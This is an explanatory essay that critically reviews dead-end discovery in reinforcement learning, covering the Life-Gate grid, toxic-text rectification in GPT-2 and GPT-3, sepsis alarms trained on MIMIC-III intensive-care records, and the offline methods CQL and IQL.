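Microsoft states that DeD provably needs exponentially less data than standard methods, which is more than the proof shows. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a learner can get the values in a dead end right without valuing everything else, because those values depend only on other dead ends and on failure. They make this argument for tables in which every entry starts at −1. But such a table meets all three requirements before any data is used, with caps of zero that forbid every action. The learner needs data to find out which actions are harmless, and the argument doesn't show how much.

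### What the second network adds

DeD trains one neural network to estimate $Q_D^*$ and another to estimate $Q_R^*$. If every episode ends in either success or failure, the probabilities of the two add up to one under any policy, and therefore

$$Q_R^*(s,a)=1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

In the running example, the values in the last column of the table equal $Q_R^*$. They are also equal in intensive-care data where every stay ends in discharge or death, so there the second network only gives another noisy estimate of the same quantity.

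A second estimate can still help if its errors differ from the first's, but both networks learn from the same data with the same algorithm, and overestimation tends to make both values too high. Flagging a state only when both values are low will therefore give fewer false alarms but miss more dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues use the second network for confirmation and say it would be redundant if $Q_D^*$ and an accurate threshold were available.

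The values $1+Q_D^*$ and $Q_R^*$ differ when an episode can end without success or failure. In a chess position where the best possible result is a draw, $1+Q_D^*$ is 1 because the player can avoid losing, and $Q_R^*$ is 0 because the player can't win. They can also differ if an agent can postpone the end forever, since it then never fails or succeeds. $Q_R^*$ is never above $1+Q_D^*$, and the gap reflects the chance of avoiding failure without succeeding.

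### The Life-Gate grid

Fatemi and colleagues checked the theory on Life-Gate, a grid in which an agent tries to reach a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". The agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. In ordinary cells, there is a 40 per cent chance that it drifts one cell to the right whatever it chose. Walls block movement but do no harm. In the dead-end region, the agent's choices have no effect. At each step it moves right with probability 0.7 or stays put with probability 0.3, until it reaches a death gate. Crossing ten columns of the region takes about 14 steps on average. The agent observes only its coordinates and gets no signal when it enters the dead-end region.

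The experimenters ran ordinary Q-learning on the two auxiliary problems and stopped before the values had fully converged. Nearly all cells in the dead-end region had $V_D$ close to −1 and $V_R$ close to 0, where $V_R$ is the largest $Q_R$ in a cell. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated dead ends from most other cells. The exceptions were learning errors, including some dead-end cells in the top row that didn't meet the thresholds and a corner cell whose $V_R$ was too low.

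A looser threshold of −0.2 for $V_D$ gave earlier warnings. In a cell with a dead end immediately to its right, every action carries at least a 40 per cent chance of drifting into it, so the true value is −0.4 or lower, which is below the threshold. A warning is more useful there than inside the dead-end region because the agent still has a chance to escape.

This experiment tests the theorem more than it tests offline learning. The agent could gather new experience, and each cell had its own table entry, so the experiment avoided the problems that missing data and neural networks cause.

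### The origin of the idea in exploration

The theory began as a way to make online learning faster. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered problems with many dead ends and a distant reward, a combination they called the *bridge effect*. An agent that explores at random keeps entering dead ends and then spends more steps in them, where it learns nothing useful. If half of the actions at each step led to a dead end, such an agent would avoid dead ends for 25 steps about once in 33 million episodes.

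Their remedy is to learn the failure values alongside the values for the task itself and to explore in proportion to the caps:

$$\eta(s,a)=\frac{1+Q_D(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\bigl(1+Q_D(s,a')\bigr)}$$

This exploration policy, η, is called a *secure random walk*. If all caps in a state are zero, the agent picks uniformly. With correct values at H, the walk takes a1 about 61 per cent of the time, a2 about 39 per cent and a3 never. It fails in 19 per cent of episodes from H, compared with 48 per cent for a uniformly random choice. Exploration needs some randomness, so a cap that keeps the policy from always taking a1 is much less of a drawback here than in a final treatment policy.

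*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by two members of the team, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), describes an experiment on a simple bridge, where any step off the edge starts a fall of random length. With three standard exploration methods, Q-learning could need millions of episodes on bridges of 11 to 15 cells. With the secure random walk, it learned to cross a 25-cell bridge in fewer than 3,000 episodes. On an 11-cell bridge, learning was fastest when the agent chose every action by the secure walk rather than by its current estimate of the best route. The bridge is close to an ideal test for the method, since the agent has almost nothing to learn except where not to step. The 2019 paper also compared the secure walk with standard methods on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

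The agent in these experiments learns which actions are unsafe by falling. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri start all failure values at 0 and call this a "presumption of innocence" because every action counts as safe until experience lowers its value. A fixed dataset contains no experience of an unlogged action such as a3, so that action would keep its cap of 1.

Another line of online work also judges a state by what the most cautious policy could achieve from it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a policy that minimises cost and ignores the task reward, and they use its expected cost to identify dead ends in deterministic problems. They argue that judging safety by the task policy is too conservative. In the running example, for instance, if a policy picks a1 and a2 equally often at H, "through" has a failure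 rate of 22.5 per cent and looks worse than "around". With the best action at H, the rate is 5 per cent. For toxic text, however, the values of an ordinary policy were more useful.

### Graded dead ends and toxic text

Strict dead ends are rare in writing, because almost any unfinished sentence has some harmless ending. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (2023) therefore introduces a *graded dead end*, a state from which failure follows with probability at least b. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and failure means that the finished text is toxic. The security condition becomes

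$$P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)\ge\lambda \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(s,a)\le 1-b\lambda$$

where $P_D$ and $F_D$ now refer to graded dead ends and to endings that are toxic with probability above b. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the token either leads to a graded dead end or it doesn't. If it does, the language model may choose it with probability at most 1 − b. The old cap, $1+Q_D^*$, is still sufficient, and it works for every b at once.

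The researchers didn't try to learn $Q_D^*$, because the maximum in its update would cover tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unseen in that context. Some would have estimates near zero, and every text would look safe. They used an update in the style of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning in which the target contains the value of the next action actually recorded:

$$r+Q_D(s',a')$$

This estimates $Q_D^\pi$, the value under the policy that produced the data, and avoids extrapolating to tokens in the target that the data doesn't contain. $Q_D^\pi$ is never above $Q_D^*$, so the security guarantee still holds, though the caps can be stricter than necessary.

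Replacing $Q_D^*$ with $Q_D^\pi$ is also useful because an optimal writer could rescue nearly any sentence, so even a perfectly known $Q_D^*$ would raise few warnings. $Q_D^\pi$ estimates how often a text turns toxic when a typical model finishes it. The same substitution would be riskier in a hospital. If doctors always gave the wrong drug in some state, its value under their policy would be −1, and the state would look like a dead end even though the right drug could save the patient.

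The researchers took the first 11 tokens of online comments and had a language model write ten continuations of each. A classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, and they kept the most and least toxic of each ten, which gave about 312,000 training texts. The value network, a small version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, lowered the probabilities of risky tokens at each step, while the language model itself stayed unchanged. This setting was easier than a hospital's because the researchers could generate more data whenever they wanted it.

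They added a cutoff, c, and replaced the cap with

$$\frac{1+Q_D(s,a)-c}{1-c}$$

The cutoff c removes any token for which $1+Q_D$ is at or below c. This matters because language models spread probability over many tokens, so a risky token's probability can already be below its cap. For example, a token with probability 0.05 and a 90 per cent risk of toxicity has a cap of $1+Q_D = 0.1$, which leaves it untouched. With c = 0.4, the model can't choose it.

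The researchers had GPT-2 generate 25 continuations for each prompt in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and counted how often an automatic scorer rated at least one of them toxic. They compared rectification with a simple filter that generates up to four drafts, stopping at the first acceptable one or keeping the least toxic if none is acceptable.

| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
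|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| Rectification, c = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Rectification, c = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Rectification, c = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Filter with up to four drafts | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Rectification, c = 0.4, plus filter | 4.6% | 0.6% |

Rectification clearly works, but its advantage over the filter depends on a strict cutoff, and the filter alone did slightly better on non-toxic prompts. Rectification is more efficient, since the filter has to generate up to four times as much text. The two methods also work well together.

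A strict cutoff makes the model less fluent. On a set of especially toxic openings, with c = 0.3, rectification cut the larger GPT-2 XL's share of toxic continuations from 61.1 to 10.1 per cent, but raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.5 to 21.6. With c = 0.1, the toxic share was 23.8 per cent and perplexity hardly changed.

Human judges compared the stricter version with Self-Debiasing, another method that adjusts token probabilities, on 150 of these openings. They judged the stricter version's text less toxic in 26.6 per cent of cases, more toxic in 15.3 per cent and equally toxic in the rest. The gap was wider under the automatic scorer, with toxic shares of 10.1 per cent for the stricter version and 29.5 per cent for Self-Debiasing.

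The same value network, trained on data from GPT-2 XL, also worked on GPT-3, a much larger model with the same vocabulary. With c = 0.3, the toxic share fell from 53.8 to 4.9 per cent. Threats fell only from 16.2 to 7.5 per cent, and the researchers suspect that the classifier is the cause, because only 0.3 per cent of its training comments were threats. A value network can predict only the failures that its reward detects. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are old models, so we can infer little from these figures about how much the method would improve current ones.

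One practical drawback is that each new kind of unwanted text needs its own value network. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, removed it by splitting the value into two parts:

$$Q_D^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the expected features of the finished text, and w gives the weight of each feature for one subject, such as toxicity or negative sentiment. The computationally demanding part, $\psi^\pi$, is the same for every subject. Adding a subject only requires fitting a new w by linear regression, so two models are enough for any number of subjects. On sentiment control and detoxification, Cao and colleagues beat five earlier methods and roughly matched the best one. On an instruction-following model with 6 billion parameters, their method reduced toxic text considerably more than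 instructing the model to avoid it.

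## Estimating dead ends from intensive-care records

After testing DeD on the Life-Gate grid, Fatemi and colleagues applied it to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support these patients' circulation with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Both treatments can also do harm, so an alarm for risky doses could be useful. But unlike in the grid, the true dead ends are unknown for patients, so nobody can check the alarms directly.

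### The patients

The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of routine care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adults and 53,423 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. Researchers get access after taking a course on protecting human subjects and signing an agreement not to try to identify patients. A newer version, MIMIC-IV, covers 94,458 intensive-care stays at the same hospital, according to *M3*, a paper on tools for querying MIMIC-IV.

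Fatemi and colleagues selected adults with a presumed onset of sepsis and at least 12 hours of data. This gave 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 (9.6 per cent) died within 48 hours of their last observation. Each record covers at most 72 hours, from 24 hours before the presumed onset to 48 hours after it. The terminal state "death" is the last record of a patient who died, which can precede biological death by hours or days, for example when staff disconnect life support. The researchers trained their networks on 75 per cent of the patients, validated them on 5 per cent and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent (2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors).

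### From a chart to 25 pairs of values

The researchers divided each record into four-hour steps, at most 18 per patient. They averaged each of 44 variables, such as heart rate and lactate, within each step, and filled gaps with values from similar records. They grouped fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, for 25 possible treatments.

Four-hour steps are conventional, but they lose the order of events within each step. If a patient's blood pressure falls in the first hour and a drug restores it in the third, the step contains one average pressure and one dose. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got the best overall performance and stability from policies with steps of one or two hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a study with virtual diabetes patients, reports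 that a model trained on fixed steps can adapt poorly to the irregular timing of real decisions, and that tests on records divided in the same way can't reveal the problem.

One step's measurements give too little information about a patient, so a recurrent neural network condenses the history into a state of 64 numbers. At each step, its input is the 44 current measurements and the previous treatment. The researchers trained it so that a second network could predict the next measurements from the state and the current treatment. This prediction task doesn't involve survival, but the state partly reflects how ill the doctors thought the patient was, because the previous treatment is an input.

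Two more networks take this state and output $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ for all 25 treatments. The researchers trained both with Double DQN, which reduces overestimation but doesn't remove it.

Deaths are rare in the data, and only the last transition before a death carries the reward of −1. The researchers therefore added two of these transitions to every 62 drawn at random from the training data. If patients averaged 15 steps, the 62 would include only 0.4 such transitions on average, so adding two would make them about six times as common.

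Oversampling helps the networks learn from deaths, but it also distorts the values they learn. Suppose a treatment in some state leads immediately to death in 10 of 100 cases. If deaths are made six times as common, the training data contain 60 deaths in 150 cases, and the network learns a risk of 40 per cent instead of 10. The theorem that equates $-Q_D^*$ with the lowest achievable probability of failure assumes the true transition probabilities, so these networks' outputs can't be read as literal probabilities.

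### Flags and the median rule

DeD raises a red flag when $Q_D$ is at or below −0.25 and $Q_R$ is at or below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. DeD applies these thresholds to a treatment's own values when flagging a treatment, and to the median values over all 25 treatments when flagging a state.

The value of a state is the value of its best action, but the median is less sensitive than the maximum to a few overestimated actions. In a true dead end, the two are equal because all 25 values of $Q_D^*$ are −1. If the network gets 24 of them right but outputs 0 for a combination of doses that doctors never gave to such patients, the maximum becomes 0 and the state appears perfectly safe. The median stays at −1 unless the network overestimates at least 13 of the values.

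However, the median can flag a state that has a low-risk action. At the junction H in the five-state example, the true values of $Q_D^*$ for the three actions are −0.05, −0.40 and −1. The maximum correctly shows that a1 carries only a 5 per cent risk, but the median is −0.40, low enough for a red flag. H isn't a dead end, though a warning there would still be useful because two of the three actions are dangerous.

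Training still uses the maximum value across the 25 treatments. If the learning target used the median instead, the values would estimate outcomes for patients whose doctors always pick the 13th-best treatment, and many patients who could be saved would appear beyond saving.

The median therefore protects only the final reading. An inflated maximum still spreads to the values of the recorded treatments, which can raise the median too. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation probably still affects their networks.

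### Choosing the thresholds

A threshold of −0.25 is far from −1. With exact values, it would flag a state in which the median treatment, followed by the best possible care, still saves three patients in four. Fatemi and colleagues examined histograms of the estimated values and chose thresholds that kept both false alarms and missed deaths low. The histograms they present show test patients. If they used these patients to tune the thresholds, the flag rates below look somewhat better than they would on new patients.

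Since $Q_R^*$ equals $1+Q_D^*$ in these data, thresholds of −0.25 and 0.75 mark the same level of risk.

### How many patients DeD flagged

The table shows the percentage of test patients with a flag at various times before their last record. Each row includes only patients whose records go back that far.

| Hours before last record | Red state, non-survivors | Red state, survivors | Red treatment, non-survivors | Red treatment, survivors | Yellow state, non-survivors |
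|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| 24 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| 12 | 14.7 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 17.6 |

Twenty-four hours before the end, 12.2 per cent of treatments given to non-survivors had a red flag, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Forty-eight hours before, 2.7 per cent of non-survivors were in a red state, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. The percentages imply small numbers of patients, about 30 of 246 non-survivors at 24 hours and 5 of 185 at 48 hours.

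The false-positive rates are impressive given how few patients die. At 24 hours, about 26 non-survivors and at most four survivors were in a red state, so nearly nine in ten of these patients died. But clinicians at the bedside don't know how many hours of the record remain. A survivor can be falsely flagged at any of up to 18 steps, so the share flagged at least once may be well above the rate in any one row.

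Red flags lasting eight hours or more were also much more common among non-survivors (about 32.6 per cent) than survivors (0.5 per cent). Fatemi and colleagues regard this as consistent with their theory, which it is if the flags are read as a sign of high risk.

The persistence of the red flags is less convincing as evidence of dead ends. A patient in a dead end can't leave it, so a correct red flag would stay on until death. Only 13.9 per cent of non-survivors were flagged red throughout their final eight hours, and 5 per cent throughout their final 24. The percentages may not cover exactly the same patients, but they suggest that many long red flags cleared before death. Either those patients were not in dead ends, or the estimates rose when they should have stayed low.

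### The hours before the first flag

To see what happens before a flag, Fatemi and colleagues aligned test patients by the time of their first red or yellow flag. They kept those with at least 24 hours of data before it and 16 hours after it, which left 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors. About half of these patients survived, so a first flag of either colour is far weaker evidence that a patient will die than a red flag shortly before the end of a record.

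On average, survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values before the flag. The values began to fall four to eight hours before it, around the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Blood pressure and other vital signs also shifted, as did SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. After the flag, the estimates improved slightly in both groups, then fell sharply in the non-survivors and kept improving in the survivors.

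Some of this pattern arises because the researchers aligned patients' records at the flag. DeD raises a flag when values first cross a threshold, so the average must fall before that point even if the values fluctuate at random. The four-to-eight-hour interval is also only one or two steps of data. It doesn't show that DeD could have warned four to eight hours earlier, because the researchers located the turning point by looking back from the flag.

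Fatemi and colleagues also compared the treatment each patient received with the fifth-best of the 25 by estimated value. The fifth-best had a clearly higher estimated value, even for patients who recovered, and they infer that better treatments were available. But any ranking of noisy estimates produces a gap like this. If all 25 treatments were equally safe and the estimates differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the fifth-highest would still be about 0.9 standard deviations above the average. Interpreting the gap requires comparing it with the size of the errors, which nobody knows for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

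Another, more ordinary explanation for the rise in doses is that doctors give more fluid and vasopressor to patients who are getting worse, so high doses precede death even when they do no harm. Levine and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a learner concludes that any drug may cause death because healthy people don't receive it.

### Do the flagged states include dead ends?

In patients held out of training, low values went with a high risk of death, sometimes a day or more ahead. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that their results confirm the existence of dead ends among these patients. But a good predictor of mortality would show the same pattern even if a treatment nobody tried could have saved every flagged patient. They argue on theoretical grounds that ordinary outcome prediction is no substitute for DeD, though they didn't run an outcome predictor on the same patients for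 comparison.

Decisions to end treatment further weaken the inference. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* cites a French study in which doctors withheld or withdrew treatment from 52 per cent of the patients who died in intensive care. If doctors withdraw treatment whenever a patient looks hopeless, every record of such a patient ends in death, whether or not more treatment would have worked.

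Fatemi and colleagues examined three non-survivors in detail and cite the clinical notes as confirmation of dead ends. All three patients' notes mention a do-not-resuscitate order and discussions of a move to comfort care. One patient died shortly after the family asked for comfort care only. The notes are good evidence that staff and families expected death, but this does not establish that death was unavoidable.

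Even a perfect estimate would cover only 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. In *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* (Rhee, Jones and colleagues, 2019), clinicians reviewed the records of 300 patients with sepsis who died or went into hospice care at six US hospitals, and found shortcomings in the care of 68. The most common were late antibiotics, delays in removing or draining the source of infection, and the wrong initial antibiotic. DeD's treatments don't include antibiotics or procedures to remove or drain an infection, so a patient whom no combination of fluids and vasopressors could save might still have survived with a different antibiotic.

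The same review also casts doubt on Fatemi and colleagues' inference that survivors and non-survivors did not differ from the start. They based it on the two groups looking alike before the first flag. Of the patients Rhee and colleagues studied, 40.3 per cent already had a condition that qualified them for hospice on admission, most often advanced cancer. Two patients can have the same blood pressure and organ-failure score when only one is terminally ill, and DeD's 44 variables include no cancer diagnosis to tell them apart. Fatemi and colleagues themselves suggest adding earlier illnesses to the variables.

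Microsoft suggests that reducing deaths from sepsis, which exceed 200,000 a year in US hospitals, could save tens of thousands of lives. The clinicians in the review judged only 12 per cent of the deaths even possibly preventable by better hospital care of any kind, which would be about 24,000 of 200,000. (DeD's figure of 12 per cent for flagged treatments is unrelated.) The preventable share may be higher elsewhere, since the six hospitals followed sepsis guidelines much better than most, as Laura Evans pointed out in a commentary cited in *Patient characteristics in sepsis-related deaths*. An alarm could prevent only some of the preventable deaths, and only if it sounded before the patient reached a dead end.

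### How overestimation hides dead ends

Overestimated values may lead a treatment policy to choose a fatal action, and they can keep an alarm from sounding. Suppose a patient is in a true dead end, where $Q_D$ should be −1 and $Q_R$ should be 0, but overestimation has raised the median outputs to −0.10 and 0.90. Neither median is low enough to reach even the yellow threshold, so DeD raises no flag. Because both networks must agree, one overestimated median is enough to suppress the alarm. Fatemi and colleagues note that overestimation reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so DeD's low false-positive rate may be partly due to the same error that makes it miss patients.

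The results fit this account. Four hours before the last record, 22.0 per cent of non-survivors were in a red state and 17.6 per cent in a yellow one. The yellow threshold is looser, so the yellow figure would be at least as high as the red one if it included red states. It must therefore exclude them, which means about 60 per cent of non-survivors had no flag. Some of these patients may not have been in dead ends, and sudden deaths may have no warning signs in the data. Because the true dead ends are unknown, we can't tell how many of these patients DeD missed through overestimation.

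For the same reason, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a patient can be saved. Fatemi and colleagues report that 89.3 per cent of non-survivors had no flag in their first eight hours, and they take this as a sign that most could still have been saved when they arrived. That may be true, but the absence of early flags can't establish it, because most non-survivors still have no flag four hours before the end.

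Looser thresholds catch more patients but raise more false alarms, and they can't correct a ranking in which a doomed patient has higher values than one who will recover. Correcting it requires better estimates, and Fatemi and colleagues expected methods designed for offline learning to improve the results significantly. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also consider DeD's estimates too optimistic and developed DistDeD as a more cautious successor. DeD remains a research tool. Its developers have not tested it on another hospital's data or had clinicians assess its warnings, and Microsoft states that nobody should use it to make clinical decisions.

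## Lowering the estimated value of unlogged actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the training loss to reduce falsely high value estimates for unlogged actions. The penalty lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the record, without finding out what they would have done, so those actions are less likely to have the highest estimate and be selected.

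### The penalty

CQL trains the Q-function to make this loss small:

$$\beta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The first term lowers the estimated values of actions drawn from a distribution μ in recorded states. The second raises the estimated values of the actions that people took. The weight β, which many papers write as α, sets the strength of these two terms. The last term, familiar from Q-learning, pulls the estimated value of each recorded action towards its Bellman target, y.

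In a table, the effect can be worked out exactly. An action with recorded frequency $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ contributes the following to the loss in state s, with (s,a) left out:

$$\beta(\mu-\pi_b)\,Q+\tfrac12\,\pi_b\,(Q-y)^2$$

The loss is smallest where the derivative with respect to Q is zero:

$$\beta(\mu-\pi_b)+\pi_b(Q-y)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q=y-\beta\Bigl(\frac{\mu}{\pi_b}-1\Bigr)$$

An action loses value if μ picks it more often than the record does, and gains value if μ picks it less often.

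Suppose that, in a different record of the five-state example, doctors at the junction H chose a1 for 70 per cent of patients, a2 for 28 per cent and a3 for 2 per cent. The hospital transferred the a3 patients straight away and wrongly recorded them as recoveries, so a3 has a target of 0, meaning no risk, when its true value is −1. With μ uniform over the three actions and β = 0.035, CQL gives these failure values:

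| Action | Recorded frequency | Target | Correction | CQL value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.70 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| a2 | 0.28 | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| a3 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −1 |

Without the penalty, the learner would choose a3 and every patient would die. The penalty makes a1 the highest-valued action, and any β above about 0.003 would have been enough to do this.

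The values themselves are still wrong. CQL raised the value of a1, so its risk now appears to be 3 per cent instead of 5. The value of a3 is far too high for an action that is certain to be fatal, and a policy that used $1+Q_D$ as its cap could still choose a3 up to 45 per cent of the time. A penalty that fixes the ranking may therefore be too weak to reveal a dead end, so the choice of β also matters for alarms.

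If a3 never appears in the logged data, $\pi_b$ is zero and the formula has no finite value. Training only pushes a3's value down, so the value keeps falling for as long as training continues. *RankQ* (2026) lists this as a defect of CQL, because long training can produce very large drops and a Q-function that changes too steeply from one action to the next.

### Which actions to penalise

A uniform μ puts much of its weight on actions that no policy would choose. Penalising only the action that currently looks best avoids this, but it can make μ switch back and forth between actions. If μ puts all its weight on a1, the correction for a3 is β(0 − 1), which raises a3 from 0 to 0.035 and makes it the best action. At the next update μ moves to a3, whose value drops to about −1.7, and μ then moves back.

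The usual version of CQL avoids these jumps with a softened maximum:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Minimising this expression amounts to using a μ proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, so every action gets some of the penalty and those with the highest estimated values get the most. Failure values lie between −1 and 0, so no action can have more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another, and μ stays fairly close to uniform. Other methods apply a similar penalty to every quantile of the return instead of its mean.

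### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL doesn't overestimate a policy π on average. In every recorded state, with high probability,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)\;\le\;V^\pi(s)$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the true expected return of π from s. The proof relies on what happens when μ equals π. The average correction over the policy's own actions is then

$$\beta\sum_a\pi\Bigl(\frac{\pi}{\pi_b}-1\Bigr)=\beta\sum_a\frac{(\pi-\pi_b)^2}{\pi_b}$$

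which is never negative, and is zero only if π copies the record exactly. Single actions have no such guarantee, because the correction raises the value of any action that π picks less often than the record does.

The example at H shows why the bound's conditions matter. A policy that always takes a1 has an estimated risk of 3 per cent and a true risk of 5 per cent. The estimate can be too low because μ was uniform and the policy wasn't. For a policy that chooses uniformly, μ does equal π, but the estimated risk is 33 per cent and the true risk is 48 per cent. Here β is too small to outweigh the error in a3's target and would have to be about 0.065. The theorem gives the β needed to cover errors from having few samples, but nobody can calculate the β needed to cover errors in the record itself.

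The proof also assumes that every action was recorded at least once in every recorded state, so it doesn't cover unlogged actions, which were the original problem. The required β contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite for the undiscounted values (γ = 1) used to find dead ends. For the full algorithm, which updates the policy during training, the guarantee holds only if the policy changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues analyze tables, linear functions and some neural networks, and leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

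If the loss leaves out the term that raises the values of recorded actions, the correction becomes −βμ/π_b. With a large enough β, the bound then holds for every action, but the estimates are more pessimistic. On three datasets for the simulated robot Hopper, this version underestimated returns by 23 to 157 points, compared with 7 to 43 for standard CQL. Taking the lowest estimate from a group of up to 20 Q-networks, a common precaution, overestimated returns by at least 2,000 points and by as much as 26 trillion.

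Keeping the policy close to the logged data doesn't necessarily correct the Q-function. When BEAR, an earlier method of this kind, was trained on data from an expert Hopper policy, its Q-function came to assign some random actions higher values than the expert's actions. The gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. With CQL, the logged actions generally kept the higher values.

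CQL's scores were also good for their time, especially on data from a mixture of policies. D4RL is a standard set of offline tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. With a mixture of random and expert data for a two-legged walking robot, CQL scored 91.1, while none of the five other methods scored above 3. With data from a single policy, CQL only roughly matched the best of them. Researchers still build on CQL. For example, *ANCHOR* (2026) bases a method on it that trains offline and then continues training online.

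### Learning only from recorded actions

Another approach is never to ask for the value of an unlogged action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, do this with a statistic called an *expectile*. The τ-expectile of a set of numbers x is the m that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\lvert\tau-\mathbb{1}(x<m)\rvert\,(x-m)^2\,\bigr]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(x<m)$ is 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary mean. With τ = 0.9, numbers above m count nine times as much as numbers below it, so m moves up, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest number in the set.

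Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a value function V(s) to be an upper expectile of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions, and then uses V in the target for Q:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\text{average of } r+\gamma V(s')$$

Suppose that in the original record, where nobody took a3, doctors at H chose a1 for 70 per cent of patients and a2 for the rest. The mean of the two failure values is −0.155. The expectile, which doesn't use the network's estimate for a3, is −0.066 for τ = 0.9 and −0.052 for τ = 0.99, close to the true best value of −0.05.

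IQL needs two functions, Q and V, so that the expectile favours good actions rather than lucky outcomes. Q first averages over the outcomes of each action, and V then takes an expectile over actions. Of the patients given a2, 60 per cent recover and 40 per cent enter D. A 0.9-expectile taken directly over these outcomes would be about −0.07, so a treatment that kills 40 per cent of patients would appear to have a 7 per cent risk of death.

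IQL's policy copies the recorded actions but gives exponentially more weight to those with Q above V. This also limits the damage from a rare action with a false value. With the settings Kostrikov and colleagues used for their maze tasks, a policy trained on the record with the wrongly labelled transfers would take a3 about 4 per cent of the time. This is worse than CQL, whose highest-valued action is a1, but better than ordinary Q-learning, which would take a3 every time.

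IQL and CQL scored about the same on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with totals of 692.4 and 698.5. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, IQL scored 378.0, CQL 303.6 and behaviour cloning 100.2. Few or no recorded routes through the larger mazes are good from start to finish, so a method has to join useful parts of different routes. IQL also trained about four times as fast as CQL.

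### Safe behaviour under the wrong reward

Pessimism can affect a policy more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them with the true rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On several Hopper datasets, the policies trained on these wrong rewards moved forward better and stayed upright longer than the policy that had collected the data. Some also beat policies trained on the true reward.

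A pessimistic learner assigns low values to anything outside the data, so it prefers paths that keep it within the recorded states and actions for a long time, whatever the reward. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest paths are those on which it stays upright. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were explicitly constrained to stay within the data, which they call the *survival instinct*.

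Good performance under a wrong reward also depends on the data. The data must include the states and actions that the best policy would visit, and every policy that stays within the data over the long run must do nearly as well as the best one. The effect disappeared when these conditions were not met. Data collected by many different policies contain many ways to survive, some of them useless, and agents needed a good reward to distinguish the useful ones. All episodes of HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, have the same length, and agents with wrong rewards at best matched the recorded behaviour in most cases.

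Robustness also depends on the algorithm. ATAC and PSPI, which are both provably pessimistic, produced the most robust agents. IQL was less reliable, and CQL trained with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walking robot's data, except for expert demonstrations. CQL's penalty alone therefore does not guarantee a survival instinct.

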